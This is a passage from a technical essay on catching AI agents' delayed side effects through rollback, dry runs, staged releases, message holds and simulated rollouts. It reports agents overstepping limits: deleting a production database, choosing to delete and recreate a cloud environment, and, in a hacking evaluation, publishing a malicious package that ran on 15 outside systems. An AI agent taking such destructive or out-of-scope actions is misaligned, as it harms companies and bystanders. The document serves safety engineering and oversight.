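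Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, use rollback for agents that repair failures in cloud systems. Before a repair of up to 20 commands, the system records the current state. After the repair, it measures how severe the remaining problems are:

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

$A$ is the set of active alerts, $V$ the set of violated service agreements and $L$ the set of unhealthy machines, each with a weight. If $\mu$ is no higher than before, the changes stay. Otherwise an undo agent restores the recorded state, and the repair agent can try another plan.

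Undoing failed attempts clearly helped. With GPT-4o, the full system solved 9 of 13 repair problems in the AIOpsLab benchmark, compared with 2 when it had only one attempt and 3 when it could retry but not undo. It also solved 9 of 18 problems in a second benchmark, ITBench, but that result is weaker evidence. In eight of the ITBench problems, the system took advantage of simulated faults that disappeared when the failing component restarted, and many real faults don't.

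Chen and colleagues also prove that no state visible between repairs is worse than the starting state. The proof assumes the system stays the same while the agents only read from it. A scheduled job violates this assumption. At 14:01, the shop has no new alerts, violations or unhealthy machines, so $\mu$ hasn't risen and the job stays. At 02:00, the job deletes the uploads without any agent issuing a command. STRATUS also turns an agent's file deletions into moves to a backup volume, but that rule applies to commands agents issue through its tools and doesn't cover a deletion cron carries out later.

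Guo and colleagues' system, Planarian, covers more of an agent's surroundings. It saves a container's files and processes together. For a remote database, it saves the old values of each row before changing it, so that it can restore them. It rejects any request that it can't undo. Saving the state after each tool call added 1 per cent to the completion time of nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20 per cent for full snapshots. On 50 database tasks, the overhead was 3 per cent, including undoing the changes.

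An agent that could return to earlier states scored 15 times as high in a Mario game as one that couldn't. That ability may not explain the whole gain, since taking snapshots without ever using them also raised the score. Planarian can fork a container too, but the fork can't use a remote service that only supports undoing. In an inaction rollout, any job that needs such a service would fail in both forks.

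Agents searching for code fixes spent 39 to 51 per cent of their time saving and restoring state, and DeltaBox cut that share to between 1 and 2 per cent. It can create 64 forks at once, in at most 5.1 milliseconds each. A rollout needs only two forks and may then run for half an hour, so faster forking would save almost no time.

| System | What it does with the saved state | Does it move the clock forward? |
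|---|---|---|
| Branches of Wang and Zheng | The agent works in several copies and keeps one | No |
| STRATUS, by Chen and colleagues | Restores an earlier state if a repair makes things worse | No |
| Planarian, by Guo and colleagues | Restores an earlier state, or the agent continues in a fork | No |
| DeltaBox, by Dong and colleagues | Restores an earlier state, or the agent continues in many forks | No |
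| SCLATE, by Jung and colleagues | Carries the agent's saved state from one session to the next | Yes, but on a single timeline |

An inaction rollout would combine forks like those of Planarian or DeltaBox with a clock like SCLATE's. None of the five runs two copies past a future event, one with the action and one without it, and compares them.

Rollback is still useful if the rollout misses the problem. Suppose the company's staff notice the missing uploads at 09:00. Removing the job from the schedule undoes the agent's action but doesn't bring the files back. Restoring the whole server to its 14:00 state brings them back but discards 19 hours of orders. The staff would do better to copy only the deleted files from the 14:00 snapshot. This only works if the framework keeps each snapshot until the jobs added after it have run and somebody has had time to notice any damage.

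## The software deployment: what a dry run shows and what it leaves out

Even with a fast clock, running two copies of a server past the next night's jobs may take half an hour. Many deployment tools already offer a dry run, which reports what the tool would change without changing it. A dry run usually takes seconds and needs no copy of the machine. It can reveal a wrong setting or an unexpected deletion before any damage occurs. But it doesn't show what happens as the system keeps running after the change, so a deployment can pass a dry run and still fail an hour or several months later.

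### What three common dry runs compute

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, creates and changes servers, networks and permissions to match a configuration file. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the planning command reads the current state of existing objects, compares it with the configuration and proposes changes that would make the two match, without carrying them out. If an agent renames a database in the file, for example, the plan may show that Terraform would delete the existing database and create an empty one.

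Terraform can plan faster by skipping the step of reading the current state, but the plan may then be wrong because it leaves out changes made outside Terraform. Even a complete plan may not show that the cloud provider will refuse a change, for instance because the account has reached its limit on servers.

Kubernetes runs software in containers across a group of machines. Its server-side dry run takes a request through every stage except storage. Kubernetes checks the sender's permission, fills in default values, runs admission controllers, which can alter or reject a request, and validates the result. It then returns the object it would have stored. Some generated values, such as names and network addresses, will probably differ in the real run. If an admission controller would have side effects, Kubernetes rejects the dry run. Kubernetes relies on a company to correctly declare the side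 effects of any controllers the company adds itself.

The stored object only describes what should run. Programs called controllers read the description and start or stop software until the machines match it. Knative's *Validating Resource Using Server-Side Dry Run*, a guide for a set of tools built on Kubernetes, points out that in a dry run these controllers don't act, no containers start and Kubernetes contacts no external systems. A web service that crashes whenever it starts can therefore pass a dry run.

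Databases allow a more realistic test. An agent can open a transaction, make its change, look at the result and roll the transaction back. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, allows this for changes to the contents of tables and for most changes to their structure. The change runs on the real data, so an address that doesn't fit a new format causes an error. However, PostgreSQL can postpone some checks until the transaction commits, so a test that is rolled back can miss errors those checks would catch. Other connections also can't see the change, so the test doesn't show whether the rest of the company's software can use the changed tables.

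This test can also have side effects. Like the unfinished address migration, it can lock a table and delay customers' orders. If the test draws numbers from a sequence, such as order numbers, the rollback doesn't return them.

| Dry run | What it checks | What it simulates | What never happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terraform plan | How existing objects differ from the configuration | The changes Terraform would make | The changes themselves |
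| Kubernetes server-side dry run | Permissions, validity and conflicts | The object Kubernetes would store | Storage, and the controllers' response to it |
| Database transaction with rollback | Whether the change works on the real data | Nothing, because the change really runs | The commit, postponed checks and use by other software |

### A comparison with no rollout

Each of these dry runs estimates how the world just after the change would differ from the world without it. This is the stepwise comparison from the first section, with no noops run forward from either state. A dry run covers only the objects the tool manages, and it uses the current state $s_t$ in place of the baseline $s'_{t+1}$, which assumes that nothing else changes in the meantime. HashiCorp warns that other changes made after a plan can alter its final effect. An agent framework can save the approved plan to a file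 and have Terraform execute that file, which determines what Terraform will attempt but not how other systems will respond.

In Kubernetes, the agent's action is storing the object. The controllers then respond without the agent doing anything more, so their response is part of the rollout. Later, a cache may discard its old values, a certificate may expire, a scheduled migration may start or more visitors may arrive. A dry run can predict the stored object perfectly and still leave out the controllers' response and all of these later events.

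Suppose a company asks an agent to remove permissions that its online shop no longer needs. A password store changes the shop's database password every two hours, and the shop then fetches the new one. At 15:00, the agent searches the last half hour of the store's log, finds no requests from the shop and decides to remove the shop's permission to read the password. Terraform's plan correctly lists this removal as the only change. A reviewer approves it, and the shop keeps taking orders until 16:00, when the password changes, the shop can't fetch the new one and every order fails.

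An inaction rollout of just over an hour would catch this if both forks included a working copy of the password store. A framework could also use the plan to identify timers that depend on the objects the plan changes. Here it would find that the password changes every two hours, and could prompt the agent to test a password change before removing the permission.

### Using plans with agents

Terraform's planning command can return different exit codes depending on whether there is anything to change. A framework can therefore let empty plans through and send the others to a reviewer. Saved plans need care because they can contain passwords in plain text.

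Kubernetes requires the same permissions for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent with credentials for dry runs could also make the change without approval. It is safer for the framework to hold the credentials and submit the agent's requests as dry runs until somebody approves them.

Coding agents also have plan modes. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model reads files and proposes changes, but it doesn't edit the files until the user approves. Terraform calculates its plan from the configuration and the objects it finds, whereas a coding agent's plan is the model's description of what it intends to do. For the clean-up job, the plan might have read "delete old temporary files every night". The user would probably have approved it, and the agent could still have typed the wrong path.

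### Outages that people have blamed on agents

A preview would have been enough to prevent some reported failures, because the damage was immediate. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* relays the founder's account that the deletion took nine seconds and left no usable backup. If that account is right, preventing the loss required someone to see the command and refuse it before it ran, and a rollout would have added little to a preview.

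An outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 lasted 13 hours, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by The Decoder. Four people told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon instead attributes the outage to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It says the outage affected one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one of 39 regions.

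Both explanations can be true, since an agent can choose a destructive step and also have permissions it shouldn't have. Either way, a plan to delete and recreate an environment would include the deletion, and a reviewer could object to it without seeing a simulated future.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a March 2026 *Financial Times* report of four high-severity incidents on Amazon's retail website in a single week. According to press reports summarized by Fortune (2026), internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but the reference was removed before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. The company said its systems had let an engineering team's error spread further than it should have in that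 case. Establishing the cause is even harder when a change takes weeks to do harm, because people and agents will have made many other changes by then.

### Knight Capital's eighth server

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, gives a detailed account of a software deployment that failed days later. People, not an AI agent, made the deployment. Knight, a stockbroking firm, settled the case for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

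The New York Stock Exchange planned to start a new programme for retail orders on 1 August 2012. To take part, Knight wrote new code for the system that sent orders to the exchanges. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signalled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

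From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. On 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market even after it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million.

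A dry run of each installation command would have missed the fault, because nobody ran the command for the eighth server. A plan like Terraform's would have found it if Knight had run one after the last stage, because such a plan starts from the intended state of all eight servers. It would have listed the one server that still needed the new code, and nobody would have had to predict what Power Peg would do. The SEC concluded that a written procedure requiring a second look at the deployment could have prevented the losses.

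Running a copy of the eight servers without orders would not have revealed the problem. Only an order with the flag could activate Power Peg, so it would have stayed inactive no matter how long the copy ran.

Replayed orders could have exposed the fault, but probably not orders recorded in July. The exchange's programme had not yet started, so those orders presumably didn't use the flag. Knight would have needed invented orders for the new programme, a copy of all eight servers and a simulated exchange to complete the trades. If each order went to a random server, 10 orders would miss the eighth server with probability

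$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{10} \approx 0.26$$

With 35 orders, this falls below 1 per cent. Once an order reached the eighth server, the fault would be easy to see, because the server would trade far more shares than the customer had ordered.

The replay also needs a baseline copy that receives only the orders that would have arrived if Knight had done nothing. Knight presumably would not then have joined the programme or sent flagged orders to these servers. Without the deployment, all eight servers still have Power Peg, so if the test sends them the flagged orders too, all eight go wrong and the faulty deployment looks like an improvement.

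Knight's response on the day shows that the old code was no longer safe. While trying to stop the unwanted trades, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, and further orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

### Staged releases

A staged release gives a new version to a small share of real users before everyone else. A company might send 1 per cent of requests to servers running the new version and compare their error rate with that of the other servers for an hour. If the new version does no worse, the company sends it more requests in steps. If it does worse, the system automatically returns all requests to the old version.

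Running servers with and without the change side by side works like a rollout in the real world, so nobody has to simulate the controllers, the caches or the visitors. The waiting period is the rollout's horizon, but any harm during the wait affects real people.

Rare faults also take longer to appear when the new version gets only a small share of traffic. Suppose an online shop gets a million requests a day, spread evenly, and the new version fails on one request in 10,000. With 1 per cent of the traffic, the new version gets about 417 requests in an hour, so the chance of seeing a failure in that time is about 4 per cent. After a day, the chance is about 63 per cent.

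Knight's release was staged too, but the new programme's orders didn't arrive until 1 August, so the earlier days could not reveal the fault. The first warnings came from about 8:01 that morning, when pre-market orders caused an internal system to send staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff did not usually read these messages, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30. A waiting period helps only if the relevant traffic arrives during it and a person or program checks the results.

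Limiting the new orders to a small share might not have kept the losses small either. Each of the 212 orders led, on average, to about 19,000 trades and $2.2 million in losses. At that rate, a trial with two orders would have lost over $4 million. A small share of traffic limits the harm only if each request can do limited damage. Automatic rollback would have spread the fault, as the staff's manual attempt did. An automatic stop would have been better, and the SEC criticized Knight for having no procedure to halt the system when it behaved abnormally.

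### Delays longer than the wait

Companies can sometimes make a delayed side effect appear sooner in a test. Suppose a web service's security certificate lasts 90 days, and an agent breaks the program that renews it. The service works normally until the old certificate expires, so a staged release with a one-day wait would not reveal the fault. The company could find it sooner by having the program try to renew the certificate during the test.

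Other delays are harder to anticipate because the side effect appears only when several conditions coincide. On 12 November 2026, many Microsoft 365 users lost access to their email in an outage that lasted almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a defect in the servers that handle connections to its services. The servers failed when some capacity was offline for maintenance, traffic from the chat and meeting service Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak.

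Microsoft had started releasing the faulty change in July. According to its own summary, quoted in Exame's *Por que o Outlook caiu?* (2026), the release took several weeks under its safe deployment process, and the change caused no problems for more than three months. Load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly less powerful machines. Microsoft ruled out AI tools as a cause, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*, so this case, like Knight, is not evidence about agents.

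Waiting a few more weeks would have made little difference unless a similar combination of conditions occurred in that time. A load test with powerful machines, the extra Teams traffic and reduced capacity might have found the defect quickly, but somebody would have had to think of that combination. The same applies to a rollout in a copied system.

The long delay also made recovery harder. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports Microsoft's explanation that its usual rollback tools could not quickly reverse a defect introduced months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update, apply it to groups of servers and restart them. If a company keeps the old version ready for only a day or two after a release, it cannot quickly revert to it when a fault appears in the third month.

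Even returning immediately to the old version doesn't reverse a trade or recall an email. A staged release can limit how many people are harmed, but it can't prevent the harm entirely.

Waiting longer also carries a risk when the change repairs a security flaw. In *A failure of implementation*, Forlini (2026) reports on outages in November 2026 at large American banks and in an internal communications system of the National Security Agency. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly implemented patches for flaws that AI models had helped to find. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that companies can't always test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit the known flaws in the meantime. An inaction rollout could make waiting look safer than it is. If the framework cuts both forks off from the network,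 no attacker can reach the unpatched server, so the comparison shows the risks of installing the patch but not those of leaving the flaw open.

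## The queued email and the published package: effects that pass through other people

An email doesn't affect its recipients while it waits in a queue. Suppose the online shop asks its agent to email 5,000 customers the new price of a coffee machine. The new price is $249, but the agent writes $49. The agent adds the emails to the mail server's queue at 17:30, and the server starts sending them at 20:00, 100 a minute.

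A framework can run a copy of the shop's systems past 20:00, with a dummy mail server to catch the notices. The queue is empty by 20:50. A second copy, run without the agent's action, sends no notices, so the two futures differ by 5,000 messages. They would differ by the same number if the notices gave the right price. Neither copy includes customers, so the comparison omits anyone who would order a coffee machine for $49, complain when the shop refuses the order or post the offer on a bargain site.

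The copy does show when the harm becomes hard to avoid. Before 20:00 the agent can still delete all the notices, but after that another 100 go out every minute and can't be recalled. How much the mistake will cost can't be learned from the copy. If 2 per cent of the customers each order one machine and the shop honours the price, it charges $20,000 less than it should have. If somebody posts the offer publicly, people who never received the email order too, and the length of the mailing list no longer limits the loss.

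### A package that ran on 15 outside systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's action spread through other people's computers. During a test of its hacking abilities, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation company had left the connection open. The package was public for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before the registry's security systems removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that had no part in the test, and the model gained access to some of that company's infrastructure.

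The model intended the package to do damage within the exercise, so the case is weak evidence of how often agents publish harmful things by mistake. The effect on the 15 systems is still a side effect in the sense used so far, because the task was to reach a fictional target and those systems were not part of it. A copy of the test machine, cut off from the network, would have shown an upload and nothing after it. Predicting the rest would have required knowing that strangers' computers would install a new package within the hour.

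According to Anthropic, the model correctly reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. When outside systems began installing the package, it took them for scripted parts of the test. Any agent that rehearses its actions in a simulator could make the same mistake unless the framework makes it obvious which calls are real.

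### Predicting what nobody can copy

Although the shop can't copy its customers, it can try to predict how they will respond. In this field, a world model is a program that predicts how an agent's surroundings will respond to an action, and many recent ones are language models. ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to simulate an agent's tools, so that researchers could look for dangerous behaviour without connecting real mailboxes or bank accounts. In WebDreamer (2024), a language model described what would probably happen after each possible action on a website, and the agent used these descriptions to choose an action.

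Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, built a more elaborate simulator that an agent uses before it touches the real tools. It handles a proposed plan as follows:

1. Fixed rules check that each tool exists and that its arguments have the right form. A helper model then checks the arguments against the tool's written description.
2. The helper model receives the tool call, the tool's formal specification and the current state of the task, and writes the reply that the real tool might give.
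3. The helper model updates the state, which is a short text. If the state is "apples in cart: 3" and the simulated tool reports removing one apple, it becomes "apples in cart: 2".
4. At the end of the plan, a judge model turns the user's request into a checklist and compares the state with it.

If the judge finds something missing, the agent gets the feedback and tries again from the same starting state, up to three times. Once a plan passes, the framework puts it in front of the user's original message, and the agent does the task with the real tools.

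For the price notice, the simulated state might be "5,000 notices queued, price $49". The judge could detect a wrong price if the user's request contained the correct one, but if the agent misread the price in a file the simulator didn't have, the plan would pass. The checklist covers only what the user asked for, so it leaves out side effects, which by definition the user didn't ask for. The simulator also can't stop the agent. If every simulated attempt fails, the agent goes ahead without a plan in its prompt.

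In *MCP-Persona*, Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a Python program that imitates each tool, instead of asking a model for each reply. They first sent real applications both valid and deliberately faulty requests and recorded the replies, which the model used to write the code. The program keeps its state in a tree-structured file, in which a user has calendars and each calendar has events, so an event that the agent creates is still there several calls later.

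Wang and colleagues tested the method on 14 tools from Lark, a workplace application for messages and calendars. They used 50 recorded requests, half of them successful, and rebuilt the exact starting state for each. The programs correctly predicted whether the real tools would carry out the request in 94 per cent of cases. Programs written from the documentation alone did so in 58 per cent, little better than chance. Fifty requests is a small sample, and the true figure for the better method could plausibly be from about 84 to 98 per cent. They use the programs to test agents, and don't propose them as a check before real actions.

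Such a program would handle the price notice much as the copied server does. It would add 5,000 messages to its file, and nobody would read them.

*Firefly*, a system for generating training data, uses a simulator that reuses a recorded real reply when a new request means the same thing as an earlier one. *Firefly* (2026) reports that 78.9 per cent of the replies that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. If no recorded request applies, the simulator returns an error instead of inventing a reply. A framework that checks actions could treat such an error as "outcome unknown" and ask a person. That would happen with most unusual messages, but it seems acceptable for a mailing to 5,000 people.

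Simulating people is less developed. *Democratizing Tool Learning* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model with 8 billion parameters to play both the tools and the user while another model learns to use tools. To play the user, the small model receives the conversation so far, the available tools, the user's goal and a description of the user, who may be an expert, a beginner or a novice. It can end the conversation by returning an empty message.

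Training with this simulated world generally improved the learning models, but that isn't evidence that the simulated users behave like real ones. Tang and colleagues say they don't have to. For an agent learning to use a weather service, it hardly matters whether the simulated forecast for Seattle is true, as long as the agent asks for the right city and reads the answer correctly. But before a mailing, the shop wants to know what its actual customers will do, so a plausible but false answer doesn't help.

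### How accurate the predictions are

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on 400 single tool calls from 167 simulated services. For each call, the model received the service's complete current state, the call itself and the tool's source code. It had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state. The correct answers came from running the code.

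The models predicted the resulting state correctly 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 per cent of the time when it changed something. With one change, they were right 36 to 72 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and with five, no model exceeded 4 per cent. Many of the wrong answers listed no changes.

The models predicted replies much more accurately than states. When a call made at least three changes and the predicted state was wrong, four of the models still wrote exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 per cent of cases. A simulator can therefore return a normal confirmation while its record of what happened is wrong, and a framework that compares two such predicted states would be comparing errors.

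These scores probably understate how well the models would check for side effects. One wrong field counts as a complete failure, and some fields, such as clock timestamps, can't be predicted without running the code. Liu and colleagues also ran the main test with the models' reasoning modes off. On the other hand, the models had the source code. The shop has no source code for other companies' services or for how customers will react, and where it does have the code, it can run it in a copy.

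Models did better on some large updates in which every item changes in the same way. A language model might therefore well predict that 5,000 notices would be marked as sent, but the customers' reactions would all be different.

Training helps a great deal in simple worlds. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on tens of thousands of recorded runs and measured how often the models predicted the next state exactly. To test longer sequences, they had agents do whole tasks in a world simulated by the models, then replayed the same actions in the real test world. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agents' success rate when working directly in the real world.

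| Test world | One step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shown three examples | One step, trained Qwen2.5-7B | Consistency ratio, trained Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77% | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| Science experiments | 73% | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| Text adventures | 49% | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| Web shop | 57% | 79.1% | 0.67 |

The web shop is the closest of the four to the price notice. Agents succeeded in about 30 per cent of tasks when they worked in the actual shop and about 20 per cent when they replayed actions chosen in the simulator.

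If errors at different steps were independent, the chance of predicting all of $n$ steps exactly would be $p^n$, where $p$ is the accuracy for one step. At 79 per cent per step, ten steps would all be right only about 9 per cent of the time:

$$0.79^{10} \approx 0.09$$

The agents did far better than this suggests, presumably because many simulator errors don't affect the task. An agent can buy the right kettle even if the simulator gets another kettle's description wrong. This is less reassuring for side effects, because nobody knows in advance which details will matter.

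An inaction rollout is also harder to predict than these tests because the environment drives every change after the agent stops. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text-based world models, describes an earlier test on text games in which language models had particular trouble with such changes. The survey adds that errors compound over successive predictions. Gecko limits this in longer conversations because the real tools run at the end of each turn and supply the correct state. In an inaction rollout, no real result arrives to correct the simulator until the prediction is already out of date.

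### When looking ahead helps the agent

Gecko raised GPT-5.5's overall score on a benchmark of 3,633 tool-use tasks from 75.6 to 81.1 per cent, and GPT-4o's from 76.9 to 84.6 per cent. In one part of the benchmark, it raised GPT-4o's score from 61 to 72 per cent, but the score fell to 61.5 per cent when Zhang and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that accepted any plan containing a tool call. Nearly all of that gain came from the judge's feedback that the agent hadn't finished, so the gains don't show that the predictions themselves were useful.

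The judge also approved one failed plan in eight, with both simulated and real tools. When a single prompt did all of Gecko's work instead of dividing it into separate steps, GPT-4o scored 58 per cent, which is worse than with no simulation.

Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, report that an agent that looks a few moves ahead gets better returns in several text games. For each possible action, a language model predicts what the agent would see next, how much reward it would get and whether the game would end. With four possible actions, looking three moves ahead takes up to 84 predictions per decision. After each game, the agent writes down short facts, such as the position of a hole in the ice, and uses them in later predictions.

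Most of the improvement seems to come from the facts. This helps in games, where an agent that falls into a hole loses one round. But an agent that sends a wrong price notice learns from the mistake only after 5,000 people have received it.

Agents can also fail to benefit from accurate predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that can process images try out actions in an exact clone of their environment, in tasks such as pushing boxes, navigating rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. Most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with the clone than without it. Some used it in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, and agents frequently misread or misapplied what they saw there. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is deciding when to simulate and how to interpret the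 result.

This is a reason not to leave the check to the agent. The framework could start the simulation itself whenever a message has more than, say, 50 recipients, and send the result to a reviewer. The reviewer would still have to decide how far to trust it. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), another survey, warns that a confidently wrong world model can be worse than having no world model.

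### After the agent stops

None of the simulators described above keeps running after the agent stops. Most predict one reply or one new state for each action, and those that look several steps ahead assume that the agent keeps acting. When the agent finishes, Gecko's judge returns its verdict and Tang and colleagues' simulated user stops replying, which is about when the price notice starts to do harm.

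It would be easy to ask a language model what would happen after the mailing, but much harder to find out whether its answers were any good. One prompt could describe the mailing and the customers, state that a day has passed and that the agent has done nothing more, and ask for the resulting orders, replies and complaints. A second would ask the same about a day without the mailing.

The shop could compare such predictions with what happened after its earlier mailings. But if all the earlier prices were right, the comparison would measure only how well the simulator predicts ordinary days.

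Rare reactions are another problem. Suppose one customer in 2,000 would post the $49 offer on a bargain site. Among 5,000 customers, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^{5000} \approx 0.92$$

If the framework saves money by simulating only 100 customers, the post has only about a 5 per cent chance of appearing in the simulation. The report to the reviewer would then probably mention some orders and a few complaints but omit the most expensive consequence. Simulating all 5,000 would fix the sampling problem, but the shop would still have no data to support the estimate of one in 2,000.

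An inaccurate prediction could still be useful. A reviewer who reads "customers order the machine at $49" may recheck the price and realize it's wrong. The simulation then works as a reminder, whether it predicts 20 orders or 200. No experiment described above tests this use.

### Holding the message

If the shop delays the notices, it doesn't have to predict what its customers will do. The framework puts outgoing messages in an outbox, holds each one for a fixed time and gives staff a button to cancel it. It can delay publishing a package or web page in the same way. Staff can then prevent the harm until the hold ends.

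But the hold does nothing unless someone or something checks the message. The chance that it prevents the harm is

$$P(\text{prevented}) = P(\text{check before the hold ends}) \times P(\text{error found} \mid \text{check})$$

As an illustration, suppose that the mail server now sends each notice as soon as its hold ends, and that the agent queues the notices at 17:30. A colleague looks through the outbox at 9:30 on working days. The table compares a 30-second hold with a 24-hour hold:

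| Situation | 30-second hold | 24-hour hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, and a program compares every price with the shop's database within two seconds | Cancelled in time | Cancelled in time |
| Tuesday, and only the colleague checks | Sent on Tuesday at 17:30 | Cancelled on Wednesday at 9:30 |
| Friday, and only the colleague checks | Sent on Friday at 17:30 | Sent on Saturday at 17:30 |
| Tuesday, and the colleague looks but doesn't know the right price | Sent on Tuesday at 17:30 | Sent on Wednesday at 17:30 |

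A 30-second hold is long enough for a program, or for a person who notices the slip while still looking at the screen, but not for someone who first has to receive an alert and open the message. The 24-hour hold gives the colleague a chance to catch the error on most days but not on a Friday, so the framework should count working hours. If the colleague checks on nine mornings out of ten and, when checking, spots seven out of ten wrong prices, 37 per cent of the wrong notices will still go out even with a well-timed hold.

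The cancel button can still help after the hold ends. At 100 notices a minute, someone who presses it five minutes into the mailing stops about 4,500 of them. Once a notice has gone out, the shop can only send a correction, which doesn't cancel orders customers have already placed.

The registry's systems found the package about an hour after it was published. If the same check had finished before the package became available, the 15 systems that ran it would not have done so. A hold that relied on Anthropic noticing the upload would have needed somebody to watch the test as it ran. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, in a review prompted by a similar disclosure from OpenAI, and the earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring of the evaluation logs among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner.

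As with dry runs, the framework should hold the credentials, because an agent with the password for the mail server could send messages without going through the outbox.

A hold can also lower the penalty from an inaction rollout by delaying the harm. With a 12-hour horizon, a 24-hour hold would remove the penalty for the mailing, even though nobody cancels the notices in an inaction rollout. The framework can prevent this by running the rollout past the end of every hold and measuring the delay from the end of the hold instead of from the agent's action.

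Long holds don't suit every message. A password-reset email is useless a day late, and a warning about a faulty product may prevent injuries only if it goes out quickly. The framework could set the length of the hold by the kind of message and the number of recipients, both of which it can read from the queue without predicting anything. It might send a reply to one customer after 30 seconds but hold a mailing to 5,000 until a named person approves it. If nobody approves the mailing, it stays in the outbox, so a forgotten check delays it instead of letting a wrong one go out.

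Delay can also make a correct message wrong, if the shop changes the price again while the notice is waiting. The framework should check the price again before sending the notice when the hold ends. The agent should also know that the notice is still pending. Otherwise it may go on to the next step, such as asking the telephone team to expect calls about a notice that no customer has seen.

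## Measuring the difference between two simulated futures

When the framework compares its two forks of the online shop's server at 02:15, one is missing the uploads that the clean-up job deleted. The forks also differ in many ways unrelated to the job, because two copies of one machine diverge even if nobody touches either. Log lines carry slightly different times, temporary files get random names, and programs take turns on the processor in a different sequence. If the framework replays two customer orders at almost the same moment, the forks may number them differently.

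The framework can learn how large the ordinary difference is by running the baseline twice. In the following illustration, with invented numbers, it starts three forks from the same snapshot, adds the job in one of them and runs all three past 02:00:

| What the framework counts | Two forks without the job | One fork with the job, one without |
|---|---|---|
| Log and cache files with different contents | 5,210 | 5,340 |
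| Temporary files in only one fork | 45 | 900 |
| Uploads in only one fork | 0 | 12 |

The company wanted the job to delete old temporary files, so only the 12 missing uploads are a side effect. They would be hard to notice among more than 6,000 differences if the framework added everything up. Subtracting the ordinary difference within each row makes them stand out, because no uploads go missing in untouched forks.

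For counts that do vary, two baseline forks aren't enough. Suppose the framework warns a reviewer whenever the fork with the action has more log lines than every one of $n$ baseline forks. If the action has no effect on the logs, each of the $n+1$ forks is equally likely to have the most lines, so the chance of a false warning is $1/(n+1)$. That is one in three with two baseline forks and one in 20 with 19. A framework that checked 50 such counts against 19 baseline forks would still average 2.5 false warnings per tool call.

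### When every action looks large

Small differences can also grow. An extra job at 18:00 may make one payment time out. The customer's second attempt uses another invoice number, so every later invoice in that fork has a different number from its counterpart.

Lindner and colleagues warn that impact penalties push agents towards inaction in environments this sensitive. Almost any action leads to a very different state than a noop would, so it incurs a large penalty. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent starts to act, the penalty may be too weak to prevent real damage, because the measure can't distinguish damage from chaotic change. This matters most when ordinary actions such as moving have chaotic effects. If only firing a weapon does, a penalty that prevents it barely restricts the agent. The problem also gets worse as agents get better at prediction, because they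 foresee more of the trivial consequences.

In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) propose describing the world by a large set of chosen variables and treating two worlds as the same if all the variables match. For the shop, these could include the number of orders, their total value and the number of uploads, but not the invoice numbers. The designer also has to leave out variables that depend directly on whether the AI is running, such as its electricity consumption. On the server, that would exclude the agent's log.

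Lindner and colleagues point out that chaotic effects can be large enough to show even in coarse variables, as when a small disturbance eventually changes the weather. They add that an advanced agent may do better if it chooses its own description of the world, in which case the designer can't keep that description coarse. This is less of a worry on the server, where the framework compares the two futures. But coarse counts can hide damage as well as noise. If a faulty script replaces 12 photographs with 12 empty files, the number of uploads stays the same.

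### Comparing probabilities

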